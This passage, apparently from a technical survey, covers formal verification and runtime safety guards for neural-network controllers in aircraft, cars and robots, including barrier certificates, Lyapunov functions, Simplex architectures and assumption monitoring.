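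Some violations the verifier finds are false alarms caused by the piecewise-linear approximation. For example, at a closing speed of 80 m/s and a gap of 20 m, the approximate condition holds, but the true condition requires a gap of 32 m. The state is outside the invariant, so the network's output there is irrelevant. Mosaic can detect such false alarms exactly. A ReLU network is a single affine map within each region where no neuron switches between active and inactive, so checking a region for a real violation involves one short formula with as many variables as the network has inputs. An exact arithmetic solver can usually decide that formula, however many neurons the network has.

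With this filter, the method is sound and complete for networks with ReLU activations, so it can also list every region of inputs where the network breaks the condition. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### The first demonstration: aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues tried the method on networks for VerticalCAS, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has 270 ReLUs in six hidden layers of 45. The safe envelope came from an earlier dL proof for the aircraft system ACAS X. The networks must avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the pilot's aircraft, and is between 6 and 40 seconds away.

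| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
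| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one failure, a pilot is climbing on the system's advice when it tells them to descend, and the near-collision follows six seconds later. The long times are for finding every failure; the first turned up within an hour and a half for every unsafe network, and in about two and a half minutes for one. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact filter because linear approximation alone produced false alarms.

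The two positive verdicts apply only to intruders in level flight. A partial search of encounters with climbing or descending intruders found failures for both networks. The verdicts also exclude the "clear of conflict" advisory, which tells the pilot that no action is necessary, so a network that wrongly issues this advisory can still count as safe.

In another case study, they trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The wind in training and testing was uniformly random, so the dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occurred.

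### The 2025 highway study

The ABZ 2025 conference gave verification teams a common problem, an automated motorway driver. The problem came with a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. Prebet and colleagues proved the envelope described above and then turned to the networks, which choose between braking, coasting and accelerating.

Before verifying the supplied networks, the researchers found that they did not follow the specification. In the specification, "brake" means that the car decelerates. In the simulator's setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification does not apply to such a car, so the researchers changed the setting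 and trained their own network.

NCubeV, the tool that implements Mosaic, found 14,917 input regions where this network broke the condition. Prebet and colleagues then started simulations from these regions to see whether the violations led to crashes. They found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which could have been avoided by braking, and 3,593 when a lead car braked hard.

They traced the fault to the training. The simulated traffic follows a model designed to study congestion, and its cars rarely make emergency stops, so the network had little chance to learn about them. The simulator also always gives the ego car its full braking power, while the specification guarantees only a lower minimum.

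For the second network, they began 80% of the training runs inside the invariant and gave each of the other cars a 15% chance per control round of starting an emergency stop. They also fixed the braking power at 5 m/s² and shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier. This network drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without crashing.

| | First network | Second network |
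|---|---|---|
| Verification time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, braking lead car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crash counts come from simulations started at failures, so they are not accident rates, and the check covered up to five cars for the second network but two for the first. The second network's larger counts therefore do not mean that it drives worse, but they do show that 1,000 clean runs had missed thousands of starting states from which the network crashes.

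The car crashed even when it made an emergency stop in 181 of the second network's cases in ordinary traffic and 40 of its cases with a braking lead car. The simulator caused this apparent contradiction of the proof because it advances the cars in short straight steps. With finer steps, the car no longer crashed under emergency braking, but it still crashed under the network's control in almost all cases.

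Prebet and colleagues also tested the first network with two safeguards based on the monitor formula. VeriPhy replaces an unsafe command with braking, and Justified Speculative Control (JSC) picks the safe command that the network ranks highest. The results below are from 1,000 runs behind a braking car, with the ego car's brakes at their guaranteed minimum.

| | Crashes | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
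| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| With VeriPhy | 0% | 16.47 |
| With JSC | 0% | 16.47 |

The unprotected network crashed so often partly because the brakes were weaker than in training. In ordinary traffic, JSC also prevented all crashes and matched the best reward of the versions tested.

The proof does not fully cover the safeguarded runs. JSC normally also checks that the surroundings match the model, but the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. The team instead tested whether the state lies in the invariant, and even then had to loosen the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. They also wrote their version of VeriPhy in Python, without the original's verified translation to machine code.

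Prebet and colleagues blame the simulator for the mismatch because the written specification supports their model. They admit that other projects may have no such document, and without one nobody can tell whether the model or the simulator is wrong.

### Joining the two proofs in one prover

In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X proves the part about the physics, another program checks the network, and an argument on paper connects the results. Daggitt, Komendantskaya, Teuber and colleagues criticise this in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) because no machine checks that the two proofs are about the same condition. Their language, Vehicle, lets users state the condition once and translates it for both a network verifier and a general-purpose theorem prover.

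The example is a car in a crosswind. Once per time unit, a network reads the car's offset from the middle of the road and corrects its sideways velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 per time unit, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. If s is the current reading and r the previous one, the network's correction must stay within 1.25 of r − 2s whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

With the correction r − 2s and perfect sensors, the next offset would equal the change in the wind, which is at most 1. Sensor errors add at most 0.5 for the current reading and 0.25 for the previous one, and the network's deviation adds less than 1.25. These bounds total 3, so the car stays within 3 of the middle. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, and the condition on the network applies again. Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four provers.

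Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, apply the same division of labour to a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too high a concentration damages the kidneys. If c is the current concentration and K converts a dose into the highest concentration it causes, the condition on the network is

c + K × dose ≤ safe limit

The model of the body is nonlinear, but K is constant for a given patient, so the condition on the network is linear and an ordinary verifier can check it. A theorem prover establishes that the condition keeps the concentration below the limit for any number of doses. This does not show that the treatment works, since a network that never gave any drug would also meet the condition.

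### The price, compared with bounded-time analysis

To prove safety for unlimited time, a team first needs an envelope and an invariant. Teams working on aircraft and cars could build on decades of control theory and earlier proofs, but for a new kind of machine, an expert has to work out both, often after simplifying the model until the prover can handle it.

Ishii's work on Autoware, an open-source driving system, illustrates the effort involved. Its path-following controller contains no neural network, but a direct model of it uses trigonometric functions, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii therefore proved an abstract version, in which the next point on the path moves towards the car along an arc. No proof links this version to Autoware's code. Instead, Ishii recorded simulated drives and checked whether they satisfied the model's assumptions, which gave an accuracy of about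 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. These figures apply only to the recorded drives.

Network size is another limit. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 were the aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs, while the closed-loop competition includes controllers with about a thousand neurons. But their method covers the whole invariant, whereas a bounded-time tool starts from a small initial set. They compared the two approaches on a car-following network with 256 ReLUs and the unrealistically strong brakes mentioned above. NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove the network safe for unlimited time, except at gaps below 8 cm, which would need a backup controller. Of four bounded-time tools, only NNV produced a conclusive result, taking 711 seconds to cover a tenth of a second of driving from 0.009% of the states. The tools were 2022 versions, and newer ones are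 faster.

Checking a network over the whole invariant can also reject a safe controller. Suppose a controller always stays 80 m behind the lead car but would act unsafely at 35 m. If it never gets that close, its loop is safe, yet it fails the check because the invariant includes 35 m gaps. A bounded-time tool that starts from the real initial states would find no violation, but its result would hold only up to its time limit. The controller would pass if someone proved a smaller invariant that excludes 35 m gaps, but this invariant would depend on the particular network, so general braking-distance formulas would not provide it.

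## Finding and checking invariant sets and certificate functions

An expert's envelope, such as the braking-distance rule for cars, provides an invariant that many controllers can share. If nobody has worked out such an envelope, or if a particular network is safe only inside a smaller set, a computer can search for an invariant. Once it finds one, the proof has to cover only one step of the loop.

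### One step is enough

In the two-neuron example, linear relaxation showed that one step takes [−1, 1] into [−0.75, 0.75]. The second interval lies inside the first, so [−1, 1] is an invariant set. Interval arithmetic gives the looser bound [−1.5, 1.5], which is too wide to show this.

Even with the relaxed bound, the next state lies in [−1, 1] if a disturbance such as wind pushes it by up to 0.25 in either direction at each step.

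Systems with a position and a velocity rarely have an invariant this simple. Any box around the resting state includes states at its right-hand edge that are moving right, and these leave the box whatever the controller does. An invariant has to exclude states with fast motion near the edge, which gives it a slanted or curved boundary. Engineers describe such a set as all the states where some function is below a given level.

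### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. A Lyapunov function V works like a distance from an equilibrium, a state where the system can rest. V decreases along every run, which shows that the system settles. In the table, x⁺ is the next state, and Ḃ and V̇ are the rates of change of B and V along a run. For example, V̇ = ∇V(x) · ẋ, where ∇V is the gradient of V.

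| | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate: values | B ≤ 0 at initial states, B > 0 at unsafe states | the same |
| Barrier certificate: change | B(x⁺) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0 | Ḃ ≤ −αB whenever B(x) ≤ 0, for some α > 0 |
| Lyapunov function: values | V = 0 at the equilibrium, V > 0 elsewhere | the same |
| Lyapunov function: change | V(x⁺) < V(x) except at the equilibrium | V̇ < 0 except at the equilibrium |

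Many papers reverse the sign of B.

The continuous barrier condition lets B rise while it is well below zero but not once it reaches zero. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and distance d, and can brake at b. A suitable function is B = v²/(2b) − d, the stopping distance minus the distance available. Under full braking both distances shrink at the same rate, so Ḃ = 0. If the car coasts, Ḃ = v, and the condition becomes

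v ≤ α(d − v²/(2b))

At 25 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the car may coast until it is 87.5 m from the obstacle. It must then brake increasingly hard, reaching full braking at 62.5 m. This assumes a controller that reacts at every instant. A sampled controller requires the discrete condition and a check of the motion between samples.

Samari and colleagues describe a stricter version in which B may never rise along a run. Many safe systems have no such function, so a relaxed version lets B rise by a limited amount at some steps, provided it is no higher after every k steps than before them.

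Even if engineers have checked that a Lyapunov function V decreases within some region X, a run might still leave X while V is falling. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, rule this out for some starting states. They find the smallest value of V among the states outside X that a single step from X could reach, then choose a level c below it. A run that starts in X with V < c cannot leave, because leaving would require V to increase, so it converges. These starting states form the certified region, which is part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system converges. If the certified region contains no unsafe states, every run that starts there is also safe.

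### Training a certificate and searching for its faults

For polynomial systems, an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming can sometimes find a certificate. But Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, give a polynomial system with only two variables for which this cannot work:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂

Every run converges to zero, yet no polynomial Lyapunov function exists. Researchers therefore often train a neural network as the certificate, usually together with the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the following loop:

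1. Train the controller to imitate a classical linear one, because joint training from random weights often fails.
2. Train the certificate on sampled states, and then both networks together. The penalty at state x is max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), which is zero wherever V falls by at least δ.
3. Search for violations by starting from random states and following the gradient towards larger values of V(x⁺) − V(x).
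4. Add the violating states to the training data and continue training.
5. Run a sound verifier on the whole region. If it finds a violation, add that state to the data and return to joint training.

The search in step 3 is fast but can miss violations, so only the last step provides a proof. For the polynomial system above, one eight-neuron candidate divided the region of interest into 16 pieces and failed in ten of them.

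A suitable formula can remove one of the conditions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli write one version of V as

V(x) = max(0, N(x) − N(0)) + ε‖x‖₁

where N is a network and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. This V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights, so the verifier only has to check that it decreases.

### Posing the check to a verifier

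The verifier α,β-CROWN proves inequalities over boxes, but a certified region usually has a curved boundary. One could ask it to prove that V decreases throughout a surrounding box, but this often fails because the corners may contain states from which the system does not converge. The tutorial by Li and colleagues instead requires at least one of two statements to hold at every state x in the box:

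- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x⁺ is still in the box

The first statement exempts states outside the region V < ρ. The second requires V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at every other state. If the verifier can prove neither statement for a whole piece of the box, it splits the piece and tries again.

In continuous time, the verifier also needs the gradient of V. It adds the gradient computation to the network's and bounds both in the same way. The product of the gradient and the velocity is harder to bound, because linear bounds on products are loose. For example, if two factors always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but the usual linear bounds allow values down to −1.

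Verifying a barrier certificate means proving that B(x) > 0 or Ḃ ≤ −αB. A control barrier function only requires that some allowed command satisfy the second inequality, so the controller, or a filter that corrects its commands during operation, must choose the command. If the plant's equations are linear in the command, testing the extreme commands is enough.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compares linear bounds of this kind with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear arithmetic. On two problems with 128-neuron networks, the linear-bound method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took about 11 and 30 minutes. The method also verified a 512-neuron network in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time on the same network. The slowest of the six problems took 36 minutes and required three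 million pieces.

### Enlarging the certified region

Training on a fixed box limits how large the certified region can be. The region cannot grow beyond a small box, but most random samples from a large box fall outside the region and provide little information about its inside. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, address both problems with a theorem by Zubov. For a run x(t) that starts at x, let

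W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖^p dt)

with positive constants a and p. The integral adds up the distance from the equilibrium over the whole run. If the run settles, the integral is finite and W is below 1, and if it never settles, W equals 1. The states with W < 1 therefore form the true region of attraction.

The first stage trains V to approximate W, drawing half of the samples from where V is below a threshold and half from where it is close to 1. This stage also simulates runs from inside the estimated region and enlarges the training box to include the farthest states that converging runs visit. For a mass pushed along a line, the position range grew from ±1 to ±27.6. The second stage searches for counterexamples and retrains V on them.

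The final check covers the states between two levels of V, c₁ and c₂. When the verifier finds a counterexample near one of these levels, it moves that level to exclude the counterexample. The pieces that have already passed remain valid, whereas earlier methods had to repeat the whole check for each new level.

| System | State variables | Region volume, best earlier method | Region volume, two-stage method | Evidence for the new region | Time for the proof |
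|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20 | 58 | proof | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof | 3.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof | 21 h |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search found no counterexample | – |
| Quadrotor in full 3D | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | over a million simulated runs | – |

The volumes are comparable only within a row, and the earlier methods used discrete-time versions of the systems. The largest gain in volume is about 150,000-fold, for the planar quadrotor. In six dimensions, this corresponds to a region about 7.3 times as wide in each direction. This result is based on a search for counterexamples, not a proof.

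Li and colleagues did prove a weaker result for the planar quadrotor. In 58 hours, the verifier showed that V decreases everywhere in the shell between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. No run can cross this shell outwards, so the set inside it is invariant. Invariance is enough for safety if the set contains no unsafe states, but it does not show that the quadrotor settles.

Both stages were necessary. Without the second stage, the cart-pole controllers always passed the simulation test but never passed the formal check. Training took between 15 minutes and five hours, depending on the system.

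### Almost right, too small, or too expensive

A certificate that is correct almost everywhere proves nothing, because a run may escape through a single bad spot on the boundary. An error at the equilibrium can also void a guarantee, as Li and colleagues found for two earlier methods whose controllers gave the wrong command there. For the mass on a line, one published controller outputs 0.37 at the target instead of 0, so the mass drifts away. Li and colleagues' formula for the controller gives the correct command at the equilibrium whatever the weights.

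Even with a correct controller, the area around the equilibrium is hard to verify. V decreases less and less as the state approaches the equilibrium, so any error in the bounds eventually exceeds the decrease. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation over [−1, 1] proves |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.25, and this bound is smaller than |x| only when |x| > 0.5. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small patch around the equilibrium and acknowledge that they therefore don't prove convergence to the equilibrium itself. Li and colleagues prove that every run from the certified region enters the set V ≤ c₁ and stays in it. In their formally verified examples, this set took up less than 0.1% of the region. For collision avoidance, such a patch is harmless as long as it contains no unsafe states.

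The 3D quadrotor has a more serious problem, because longer searches often still found states that violate the certificate's conditions, even after extended retraining. All the simulated runs converged, so the controller may work well, but it has no valid certificate. Similarly, Samari and colleagues point out that when a search finds no certificate, the system may be safe or unsafe.

A controller may also work from many states outside its certified region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports this for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. There, V decreases on a larger set than the certified region, which suggests but does not prove that runs from the extra states converge. Ledesma Martin and Pauli try to enlarge the certified region without retraining, by checking that V decreases on successive rings around the verified box and then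 choosing a higher level c.

The time needed for a proof rises steeply with the number of state variables. For Li and colleagues, it went from seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four, and six were too many for a full proof. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification in high dimensions an open challenge for the whole field. Yarbrough and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect difficulty by proving that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is therefore easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists.

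Their own tool reduces the computation by listing the regions in which a ReLU certificate is a single affine function. V is positive on such a region if it is positive at the region's corners. Its gradient is also constant on the region, so only the plant's equations remain nonlinear. The tool lists regions more than 150 times as fast as its competitors and has proved the stability of systems that other verifiers could not handle. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also works region by region and can show that a barrier certificate is wrong. An earlier method could only confirm correct ones, and it confirmed five of seven for one two-dimensional system.

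Another approach is to train the certificate to be easier to verify. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes certified training, which divides the box into pieces and penalises the worst-case bound that the verifier computes on each. For the planar quadrotor, verification was five times faster after certified training than after training on counterexamples alone. This speedup is small compared with the roughly 20,000-fold increase in proof time from two variables to four.

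### Certificates for random disturbances

All these certificates cover the worst case. If disturbances are random and occasionally very large, no useful set may be invariant, and engineers can then try to bound the probability of failure with a supermartingale certificate. This is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average:

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x)

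where E is the expected value over the random disturbance. The probability that a run from x₀ ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most B(x₀). To see why, imagine stopping each run when it becomes unsafe. Such a run contributes at least 1 to the average of B, and the average never exceeds B(x₀), so the share of such runs cannot exceed B(x₀) either.

Suppose that at each step a car's deviation from its lane centre halves with probability 3/4 and doubles with probability 1/4, and that a deviation of 10 m or more is unsafe. The average next deviation is 0.875 times the current one, so B = deviation/10 is a valid certificate. It shows that from a deviation of 1 m, the probability of ever reaching 10 m is at most 10%. The true probability is about 1.2%, so a valid certificate can give quite a loose bound.

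If random gusts of unlimited size keep arriving, the car will eventually leave any bounded lane, so no certificate can give a useful bound for unlimited time. A weaker condition lets B rise by up to c per step on average, and the probability of leaving the lane within T steps is then at most B(x₀) + cT. With ten steps a second and c = 0.000001, one hour of driving adds 3.6 percentage points to this bound. The bound depends on the probabilities assumed for the disturbances, whereas a worst-case certificate needs only limits on them.

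*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and supermartingale certificates together for systems with continuous random noise, where the certificate must satisfy a differential inequality. Its method scales better than earlier ones but is practical only up to about five state variables.

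## Guarding a learned controller while it runs

Proofs about a learned controller become impractical as the network or the plant grows. A system can still be safe with an unverified controller if a guard checks every command before it takes effect and replaces the unsafe ones. The proof then has to cover only the guard and the commands it substitutes.

Fighter aircraft already carry a guard of this kind, with the pilot in the role of the unverified controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

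### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement, called Simplex, combines the learned controller, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test and update complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with a second set of controls.

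The fallback does not have to drive well; for the following car, "brake at 5 m/s²" is enough. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof stays valid when the main controller changes, so retraining the network does not require repeating the proof.

The decision module needs a switching rule. Call a state recoverable if the fallback, taking over there, would keep the system safe from then on, and let R be the set of recoverable states. If the next check comes after T seconds, the rule is:

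allow the command u in state x only if every state reachable from x within T seconds under u lies in R

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in R at one check. If the command passes, the system is still in R at the next check. If the command fails, the fallback takes over from a recoverable state and keeps the system in R. Since R contains no unsafe states, the system is always safe. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller picks its commands.

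The braking-distance envelope for cars is a rule of this kind. When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, any gap above 28.44 m is recoverable. Suppose the gap is 35 m and the network commands the ego car to coast for half a second. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² during that time, the gap shrinks to 34 m, but the ego car would then need a gap of 39.94 m to stop safely. The decision module therefore has to reject the command while the ego car can still brake in time.

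This calculation should also include delays. If the brakes have a dead time of 0.14 seconds, as in the test-bench recordings, the car travels another 3.5 m before it slows, so the gap needed for coasting grows from 40.94 to 44.44 m.

The rule is practical only if the test for R is. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which shrinks R by the most that the state can change in one time step and switches whenever the system is outside the smaller set. This takes little computation but ignores the network's command. In the car example, it would brake at any gap below 54.69 m, the distance needed for full acceleration, even when the network only commands the car to coast.

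A more precise test simulates the fallback during operation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counts a state as recoverable if the simulated fallback respects every limit for a fixed time and ends in a small set already known to be safe. This avoids computing R in advance, but the simulation takes time at every step and is only as good as its model. Computing full reachable sets on board also covers disturbances, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives the computation required as a reason to prefer simpler switching on small computers.

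### Three ways to correct a command

A guard that rejects a command must choose another. Suppose a car is driving at 25 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 80 m away, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a guard that checks its commands every half second. The car needs 62.5 m to stop. The network commands it to accelerate at 5 m/s². If the car did so until the next check, it would be 66.9 m from the obstacle and need 75.6 m to stop, so the guard rejects the command.

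Plain Simplex substitutes the fallback's command and brakes at 5 m/s², although coasting would also have been safe.

Justified speculative control, the method that Prebet and colleagues tried in the highway study, goes down the network's ranking of commands and takes the first one that passes the check. If the top command fails and coasting, ranked second, passes, the car coasts. This requires a controller that ranks a limited number of actions, as many reinforcement-learning controllers do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds a guard called a "shield" to reinforcement learning. The shield can be placed before the controller, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements the first option as a mask that hides unsafe actions during training.

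If commands vary continuously, a guard can instead change the command as little as possible. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and a control barrier function B, negative inside the safe set, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_net‖²

subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −αB(x) and u ∈ U

where u_net is the network's command and U contains the commands that the actuators can carry out. The first constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program (if U is a box, for instance), which a computer solves quickly. With the stopping-distance barrier B = v²/(2b) − d, the constraint becomes

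v(1 + u/b) ≤ α(d − v²/(2b))

For the car above, α = 1 per second gives u ≤ −1.5, so the car brakes gently. With α = 2, the limit is u ≤ 2, so the car may still accelerate.

| Guard | Command after the correction |
|---|---|
| Fallback's command | brake at 5 m/s² |
| Highest-ranked safe command | coast |
| Least change, α = 1 | brake at 1.5 m/s² |
| Least change, α = 2 | accelerate at 2 m/s² |

The last command is unsafe if the car holds it until the next check, because half a second later the car is 67.25 m from the obstacle and needs 67.6 m to stop. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that continuous-time guarantees do not automatically extend to sampled or delayed control, so a sampled filter has to test the state predicted for the next check rather than the current state.

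The filter also needs at least one permitted command that satisfies the constraint. Full braking always satisfies it here, but a careless choice of B can leave the program without a solution. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) observe in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that the smallest numerical change may not be the best one for the task. A small steering correction could send a robot into a dead end that a brief stop would have avoided.

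### A driver who tries to leave the track

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a least-change guard on a full-size electric car. A neural network estimates how much room the car would have before the edge of the track if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance. At each check, the guard predicts the next state for 129 candidate commands and, of those that pass, picks the one closest to the driver's command. If none passes, a learned recovery controller takes over.

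A professional driver, told to drive off an oval track 6.8 m wide, reached 20.8 m/s. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the track in every session, though a wheel could have crossed the line. The guard changed the driver's command 84.1% of the time the car was moving, from 99% near the limit of recoverable states to 15% where the margin was largest. Sahin and colleagues treat the learned estimate as uncertified, so the result is good experimental evidence but not a proof.

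How often a guard intervenes depends heavily on the controller it guards. When Corsi and colleagues guarded a learned navigation controller on an indoor robot, the guard was active in only 7.8% of steps. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without the guard, and it reached its goal as often as it did without the guard. But 18 runs is a small sample, and a robot that collides in 15% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 18 without a collision.

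Other guards leave far more failures. The guard in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The inductive safety proof for Simplex assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and that the ego car's brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². An assumption monitor checks such assumptions by comparing each new measurement with the states the model allowed. If the first assumption holds, a lead car travelling at 25 m/s will still be going at least 21 m/s half a second later. If the sensor measures 20 m/s instead, the lead car is braking at 10 m/s², and the proof no longer applies.

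Braking may still prevent the crash. If the gap was 50 m when the lead car began to brake, the ego car can coast for the half second before detection and still stop with 1.25 m to spare. If the gap was 41 m, which the envelope also permits for coasting, the ego car hits the lead car at about 8.8 m/s. The guard can no longer guarantee safety, but it can make the collision much less severe. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned guard for a humanoid robot that tries to minimise the worst predicted harm when no safe action seems to remain. This guard offers no formal guarantee.

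Assumptions about the car's own brakes are harder to avoid, because the fallback relies on them too. Sahin and colleagues simulated a guard that assumes the wrong grip. With a true friction coefficient of 0.92, errors of about 0.1 did no harm, but the car left the track in 40% of runs when the guard assumed 0.72 and in 43% when it assumed 1.12. Overestimating grip made the guard intervene too little, while underestimating it led to cautious commands that could also take the car off the track. On a more slippery surface, with a true value of 0.72, overestimating was clearly worse. Runs failed 73% of the time when the guard assumed 0.92 and 17% of the time when it assumed 0.52.

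An assumption monitor cannot warn of a violation before it happens. For example, if a lead car can brake harder than assumed, the monitor cannot detect this until the driver brakes that hard. A guard therefore also needs some margin to cover the time between the violation and its detection.

### Monitoring Autoware's path follower

Ishii's study applies assumption monitoring to Autoware, driving software that people use on real roads. The node it studies steers by "pure pursuit", following the arc that leads to a chosen waypoint on the planned path, and a conventional feedback controller sets the speed. Neither part is learned, but the method would be the same if they were.

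The model places the waypoint at (x, y) as seen from the car, with x pointing forwards and y to the left. The controller picks a curvature k and an acceleration a, and the waypoint then moves towards the car according to

x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a

Pure pursuit chooses k = 2y/(x² + y²). The model also permits other curvatures, as long as |k|ε ≤ 1 and

|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε

which keeps the waypoint in a narrow band around the arc, where ε is the permitted position error. Further conditions ensure that enough distance remains to reach the target speed.

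Ishii proved two properties in KeYmaera X. The safety property is that the waypoint never leaves the band and the car's speed is within the target range whenever the car is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness property is that, while the car is moving and the waypoint lies ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations brings the car there at the right speed. A separate pen-and-paper proof shows that this simple model covers a more detailed model of Autoware's controller, provided the conditions hold at the start and at every control step.

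The monitoring had to establish whether they hold in the running node. Ishii modified the steering component to publish its target waypoint and the car's state, and simulated 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. A script then cut the recordings into windows, each running from one position of the car to its target waypoint. The results below are from two simulators, a simple one and the more detailed AWSIM, with tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s.

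| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions held, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| Some condition failed, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Some condition failed, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row was zero for every tolerance that Ishii tried, so in these experiments the car always arrived when the check was clean. The proofs do not guarantee this, because the liveness property only ensures that a suitable sequence of accelerations exists, not that Autoware will choose it. Tighter tolerances produced fewer clean windows. At 5 cm, the share in the second row fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM.

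The percentages leave out 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recording because planning or control failed. Runs tended to fail on sharp bends, where a monitor would be particularly useful. The proved properties concern reaching waypoints, not avoiding collisions.

Ishii checked the recordings afterwards, so the monitor never intervened. The check is fast enough to run on board, but a guard that switched to the fallback whenever a condition failed would have done so in about one window in six in the simple simulator and more than one in five in AWSIM. Many of these switches would be false alarms if the model is stricter than safe driving requires.

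### Monitoring a certificate that holds only on average

A supermartingale certificate requires only that its function does not rise on average, so a single rise does not disprove it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how to detect violations with a statistical test based on betting.

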